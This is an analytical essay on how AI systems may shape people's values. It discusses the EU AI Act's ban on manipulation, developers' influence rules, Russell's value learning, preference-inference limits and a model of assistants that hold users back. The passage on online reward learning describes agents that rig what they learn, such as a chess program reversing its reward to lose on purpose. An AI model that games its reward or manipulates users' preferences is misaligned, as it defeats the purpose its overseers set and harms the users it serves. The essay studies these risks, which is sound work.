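The table applies each rule to the four cases. It leaves out empowerment, which has no formula to apply.

| Rule | Tutor | Therapist | Feed | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Allows | Allows | Allows | May forbid |
| Reflective endorsement | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Bounded influence, compared with no AI | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
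| Bounded influence, compared with a human in the role | Allows | Allows | Depends on the role | Forbids if it persuades far more people than a human would |
| Epistemic integrity | Allows | Allows | Forbids if its claims are checkably false | Allows |
| Self-determination | Allows if the pupil can stop | Allows if he can stop | Disputed | Allows if listeners can walk away |
| Role-based norms | Allows | Allows | Depends on the role | Allows if it is openly an advocate |
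| Symmetry | Forbids if it changes her values | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

These verdicts assume limits tight enough to catch a large change. The test of inner coherence gives the oddest results. The feed passes because it leaves Bob with no inner conflict, but the advocate may fail because a listener who has come to care about animals still craves bacon.

Epistemic integrity comes closest to the common verdicts, at least where someone can check the feed's claims. If a designer added the requirement that people can stop, she would have a short rule that most people might accept for tutors, therapists and crude propaganda. This is the best evidence for the procedural position, because it shows that designers can rule out much bad influence without deciding what anyone should want.

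The rules give different verdicts on the advocate, and better evidence about its effects wouldn't change that. One designer thinks that true claims and valid arguments are exactly what ought to change people's minds, so an AI that is very good at them does no wrong. Her colleague worries about one side of a moral question having an advocate that nobody can out-argue, and about listeners who can't tell a sound argument from one that merely seems sound. The two can agree that every claim was true and that eight in ten people were persuaded, and still disagree about whether honest influence can be excessive.

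### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have already written a rule of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, bans certain manipulative AI systems from the market and from use. Several conditions must hold together, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
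- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording is current. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 in response to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the amendment added two bans to the existing eight, effective 2 December 2026, and did not roll back anything already in force.

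The baseline is the decision that the person would otherwise have taken. The article doesn't define "otherwise", but it most naturally refers to what she would have decided if the same system hadn't used the forbidden technique. Under this reading, a court wouldn't have to imagine a world without feeds. The comparison is between decisions rather than preferences, so a slow change in someone's tastes falls outside the ban until it leads her to a harmful decision.

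The words "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" play the same role as Kanwal and Tran's tolerances, and regulators and courts set the thresholds case by case. The main value judgement is in the condition about harm. Impairing someone's autonomy isn't enough to trigger the ban, even though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies people's ability to make autonomous decisions as the underlying goal, and the Bundesnetzagentur also mentions individual autonomy. For example, the therapist might lie to the gambler about his bank balance to keep him at home. The lie is deceptive and changes his decision, but if it does him no significant harm, this provision doesn't forbid it.

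The tutor and the advocate don't use the forbidden techniques, so both are lawful under this provision. The feed's status is uncertain, because a regulator would have to show that ranking posts by predicted clicks is a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and that Bob made a harmful decision as a result, such as refusing medical treatment. If he only watches more videos and feels content, the ban probably doesn't apply. The ban is deliberately narrow, which has the advantage that people who disagree about how to live can still agree that tricking someone into serious harm is wrong.

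### Rules that developers write for their own models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI revise theirs, so the wording below comes from particular versions.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models limits how they may influence people. Claude may offer evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would be reluctant to disclose its influence, or if the person would be upset to learn of it.

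That rule depends on how a person would react if they knew what was going on. It protects natural Bob, who would be horrified to learn what the feed was doing. It protects him less well once he is converted, because he might thank the feed for changing his mind. The rule rests on the judgement that giving reasons is a better way to change minds than exploiting weaknesses, and on a view about which emotional appeals are relevant. The constitution also compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides. Claude is meant to be restrained in promoting its own views because it talks with so many people. An unprompted campaign for vegetarianism would go against that, even if every argument in it were honest.

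The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, whether through manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The implied baseline is what a user would conclude from a fair presentation. Someone has to decide which viewpoints a fair presentation includes, and that is what is in dispute with Bob's theories. The ban on agendas also fits Alice's case poorly, because soothing her was hardly an agenda in the ordinary sense. The Model Spec's separate rule against flattery fits her case better.

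Unlike Article 5, neither company's rules make harm a condition of a breach. The therapist that lies about the gambler's bank balance would break both companies' rules on honesty, even if the lie saved his house.

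## What this means for the claim that value learning is neutral

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules that limit how their models may influence people, so those rules are clearly not neutral. Value learning seems to offer a neutral alternative because its designers don't have to write down any values. The system learns what each person wants, whether they are devout or atheist, and helps them get it.

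### A machine with no interests of its own

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a prominent proposal of this kind. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, criticises the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and leaving it to find the means. People can rarely state what they want completely and correctly, so a capable machine may achieve the stated objective at the expense of what they wanted. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for building machines differently:

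1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell compares such a robot to an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own. He wants machines that respond to people's values and needs "whatever they are". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of human values into the machine.

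The uncertainty in the second principle gives a machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel Leila's newspaper subscription. It estimates a 60% chance that she would rate the cancellation at 10 and a 40% chance that she would rate it at −10. Cancelling without asking is worth 2 on average. If it proposes the cancellation and lets her refuse, she accepts only when she wants it, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Russell cites a proof that, for similar reasons, a robot unsure of people's preferences never loses by letting them switch it off.

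Russell's main concern is control, but his proposal also gives the best argument for neutrality. Two designers who disagree about newspapers could build the same assistant for Leila, because only her preferences determine what it does.

The argument assumes that Leila's preferences are a fact that the assistant can discover but not alter. Suppose it could first send her a month of articles about her newspaper's mistakes, after which she would rate the cancellation at 10 regardless of what she thought before. If the objective counts her ratings after the articles, the assistant now expects a rating of 10 instead of 6. It is still uncertain about her preferences and still has no interests of its own, but it gains by changing her mind.

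Russell lists this among the open problems. He separates a philosophical question, how to decide for someone whose preferences change, from a practical one, how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* attributes a sharper question to him, whether someone who prefers A to B could ever sensibly choose to prefer B. Some people do choose something like this. Daniel set out to like jazz, but Bob never set out to believe conspiracy theories. A system that learns only what each man prefers now would need further instruction to treat the two changes differently.

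### A rational agent and its mirror image

The third principle has a problem even when preferences stay fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI can't use behaviour alone to separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and so includes all her rationality and biases. Her behaviour is π = p(R), where π covers what she would do in every situation. They assume the AI already knows all of π, so watching her for longer can't help.

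Imagine a canteen customer who always takes fruit rather than cake. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | His rating of fruit | His rating of cake | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what he rates highest |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes what he rates lowest |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes fruit, whatever his ratings |

An AI trying to help him would bring him fruit on the first explanation and cake on the second, and on the third it wouldn't matter which it brought. The first two explanations are an example of a general rule. For any planner p, we can define a mirror planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Every explanation of a person therefore has a mirror image in which she wants the opposite of everything but behaves in exactly the same way. Asking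 her what she wants doesn't help, because her answers are part of her behaviour. The anti-rational customer would say that he wanted fruit even though he wanted cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't decide between these rival explanations by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so an explanation and its mirror are about equally simple. The indifferent explanation is among the simplest, because it consists of a record of the behaviour and a reward of zero.

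They also argue, without proving it, that any explanation we would find reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also depend on using a programming language that expresses operations such as negation briefly. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the shortest.

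An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This refutes the idea that a machine could learn values from observation alone, but it weakens the claim of neutrality less than the word "normative" suggests. People who disagree about nearly everything else agree that the canteen customer isn't anti-rational, so a designer can rule out that explanation without taking sides on how to live.

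Other assumptions are more contentious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Interpreting Nora's clicks requires an assumption of this kind, because they could reflect a new taste, a false belief or a lapse.

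Evidence about how a person reasons might narrow the possible explanations of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls her opponent's bet, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Suppose we could read her reasoning. If she calls when her cards make her likely to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she calls when his manner suggests that she will lose, we would conclude that she wants him to win. But we would first have to know which of her brain states represent her cards and which represent his manner. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

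The same framework describes manipulation. After exposure, Bob may be rational with a new reward function, or he may have his old reward function and no longer act on it. Both explanations fit everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts him in a situation where his own behaviour serves that function badly. The feed has overridden Bob's reward function if we go by natural Bob's ratings but not if we go by influenced Bob's, so the designer has to choose a reward function before she can apply the test. The definition also lacks a natural default, so even an AI that merely fails to make an irrational person rational counts as overriding him. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

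### Learning that the AI can't steer

Even with suitable assumptions, an AI that acts while it learns may gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. Banking scores 10 by the banker's reward function and medicine scores 1 by the doctor's, so the child gets a higher score by asking a parent who will name banking.

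They define two properties. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the AI's actions can reveal it but not change it. Formally, some rule η must assign probabilities to reward functions in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Here ρ is the learning process, h is the complete record of what the AI did and saw, and ξ is the AI's prior, the probability it gave each possible world at the start. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the AI expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

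The child follows the same learning rule throughout, yet its properties depend on the prior.

| The child's prior | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

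In the first case, asking either parent reveals a fact. In the last, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In one possible world of the middle case, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is then certainly right if the child asks the mother, and medicine is certainly right if the child asks the father. No rule can assign that world a single right answer, so the process is influenceable. But each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child can't make banking more likely on average.

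An AI can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is rewarded for winning and plays White or Black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded if White wins, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses its reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

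A riggable learning process can lead to a choice that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses one point under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, and the child knows what each parent will say. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father gives 1, even though asking the father is better by both reward functions.

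Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An AI that maximises whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write it itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is to maximise the reward someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on. They tested the idea in a small simulated grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking them, stayed officially undecided and went for the money. It expected 4.9 points but earned −0.1 by the doctor's standard. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

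The remedy needs a default, which in these tests was to ask the mother. When the parents might disagree, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Armstrong and colleagues scored it at 2.45 instead of the 5.2 it expected, because they had made the mother's answer the correct one. If the father had been the default, the same behaviour would have earned 5.2. The mathematics prevents the agent from choosing whose answer counts, but a person still has to make that choice. An AI can also be uninfluenceable by wanting every child to be a banker, whatever anyone says.

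These definitions support Russell's proposal in its basic version, where the person knows her own fixed preferences and the robot starts with a prior over what they might be. Her preferences are then a fact about the world, and learning them is uninfluenceable. If her preferences can change, someone must decide whether the robot should learn the ones she has now or the ones she has later, and after which events. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to decide a great deal in advance.

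### An assistant that holds its user to her past

Learning only from its user doesn't guarantee that an assistant leaves her values alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models an assistant whose only values are an average of its user's past ones, and in that model the assistant still changes her values.

They represent values as positions in a space, but a single line is enough to show the effect. V is the user's position, M is the assistant's estimate of it, and E is the "optimal" position for current social conditions, which drifts over time. Without social influence and random variation, the rules are

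V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The learning weight w measures how strongly experience pulls the user towards E, and λ measures how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The paper calls α "alignment strength", a term it concedes is unusual. In the equations, α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her.

Suppose E drifts by 0.01 a step, w is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. In the long run, E, V and M all move at the same speed, which lets us work out how far the user lags behind E:

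1. The assistant's estimate moves by 0.05 times its distance from the user. To move 0.01 a step, it must be 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 behind her.
2. If α is 0, only experience moves the user, by 0.1 times her lag. To move 0.01 a step, she must lag by 0.1.
3. If α is 0.2, the assistant also pulls her back by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a step. Experience must then pull her forward by 0.05, so she must lag by 0.5.

The general formula is lag = drift × (α + λ) ÷ (λw). She is ten steps behind the environment without the assistant's influence and fifty steps behind with it. The distance between her and the assistant's estimate is 0.2 in both cases, so an engineer who checked only how accurately the assistant represents its user would get the same result whether or not the assistant was holding her back.

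Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in the environment. Users with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) adapted quickly. Those with strongly influential ones (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants, which still matched them well. In an extension of the model, social conditions partly follow people's values. If the rate at which they follow is 0.1 and the other numbers are unchanged, society changes half as fast as the outside pressure when there is no AI influence and a sixth as fast when α is 0.2.

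The model makes the strong assumption that the assistant can only pull its user towards her past and can't teach her anything that would help her adapt. The theorem that more influence always increases the error depends on that assumption, so it doesn't apply to a good tutor. But the model does show that an AI without values of its own can still affect what someone values, which is enough to count against the claim that value learning is neutral.

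Calling the effect a "lag" also presupposes that E is where she ought to be. In a society that is becoming less tolerant of a religious minority, holding intolerant views makes life easier, so E moves towards intolerance. A woman whose assistant keeps reminding her of her old principles lags by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and many of us would admire her for it. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical prescription, and accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Without the word "optimal", their result is that the assistant leaves her 0.4 away from where she would otherwise have been. That difference from the inaction baseline is a fact within the model, and it doesn't tell us whether the assistant has harmed her.

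The remedies raise the same issue. If the assistant updated its estimate ten times as fast, the user's lag would fall to 0.14, but the assistant would also adopt any new taste ten times as fast, including one she had just picked up from a feed. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from E, which requires knowing the optimal values.

### Choosing what to align with

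The designers of all these systems made ethical choices while solving technical problems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that this is hard to avoid. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first work out how to align AI with any values and load the right ones later, because the method of building an AI may limit which values it can hold. For example, reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that maximise happiness better than theories of rights.

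Suppose a designer wants an assistant never to undermine anyone's religious faith without their consent. A penalty wouldn't guarantee this, because enough later reward would outweigh it, just as later reward outweighed natural Bob's low rating of exposure. The designer could use an absolute constraint instead, but Gabriel notes that the designer would have to specify it fully in advance, and that trained systems tend to respect such constraints only approximately.

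Learning values from people doesn't remove the ethical questions either. Gabriel asks whose behaviour the AI should learn from, and whether the data should include clearly unethical people. People can also be mistaken about what is good, so a record of what they choose doesn't establish what an AI ought to do.

A defender of Russell could reply that the machine is meant only to serve people's preferences, not to decide what they ought to want. But serving preferences is one of several possible goals. Gabriel distinguishes six, and they call for different actions when Alice orders a burger after her assistant has soothed away her worries.

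| Align with | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Orders the burger, because her latest instruction cancels the earlier one |
| Expressed intentions | Orders it, because she means what she says |
| Revealed preferences | Orders it, because she has been choosing burgers |
| Informed preferences | Orders it only if she would still want it after learning the risks and reasoning well |
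| Interests | Suggests something healthier |
| Values | Depends on the moral principles, such as whether adults may run their own risks |

Gabriel thinks revealed preferences are an especially weak guide, partly because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little, and an AI that served those wants would help keep her in that position. He favours principles that combine several of the six goals. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that work on the normative side of alignment is comparatively rare, and warns that separating it from the technical side obscures how they interact.

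### Useless, partial or neutral enough

Value learning is still useful. Leila's assistant serves her better by asking than by guessing, and nobody seriously disputes the assumptions it needs, such as that she isn't anti-rational. A designer who gave up on learning would have to write in her own guesses about what Leila wants, which would be less neutral.

A second conclusion is that value learning is not neutral. This is correct as a general claim, because facts about a person's preferences don't determine which self's ratings to learn or what default to use. It fails when every reasonable assumption leads to the same policy, as with the music player whose owner always wants quiet at work.

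The third conclusion is that value learning can be neutral enough once its designers state their assumptions and let others contest them. By Gabriel's standard, "neutral enough" means that people with opposed ideas of a good life could accept those assumptions for the purpose at hand. An AI language tutor could probably meet that standard, but this would be much harder for an assistant that chooses political news.

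Disclosing an objective's assumptions isn't enough. A company could announce that its feed counts only the ratings people give after it has influenced them, and the feed could still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The company can't rely on users to object either, because Bob has no complaint once the feed has influenced him. People need the chance to contest the assumptions before the system influences them, and some of those people should be outsiders who don't use it. Letting users rewrite the objective while the system runs would carry the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identify, since the AI might gain by influencing what they write.

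### What a designer should document

A statement that a feed "learns what readers want" gives nobody anything to contest. A useful record would state each assumption and what would happen under a plausible alternative. For Nora's news feed, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Entry for the feed | Effect of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence of a preference | A click counts if she reads on for a minute | If every click counted, she would see more sensational headlines |
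| Which preferences the system considers possible | Any mix of forty news topics | If it allowed for a wish to read less news, it could learn that she had one |
| Whose ratings count | Hers from her first month and her latest month, equally | With only the latest month, the feed would serve any taste it had created |
| Default course | Ordinary news | A newest-first default would favour whoever posts most |
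| Speed of updating | Mostly the last twenty sessions | With two sessions, it would follow real changes sooner, but also passing moods |
| Limit on influence | At most five points from the default on any political issue | With no limit, it could move her as far as her clicks rewarded |
| What she can change while it runs | Topics, but not the scoring | If she could change the scoring, the feed might gain by influencing how she set it |

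The second row is easy to overlook. A system that gives a preference zero probability in its prior can't learn it from any amount of evidence. If the designers of Nora's feed never considered that a reader might want less news, the system will treat every evening she spends away from the feed as a change in her taste for topics.

The last column requires experiments, so the record takes more work to produce than a list of principles. The designers would have to run the feed under each alternative, on simulated readers or volunteers, and report how far the results differ. Critics can leave an assumption alone if the results barely differ, but if they differ a lot, the designers should also say who made the choice, why, and how someone who disagrees can get it reviewed.
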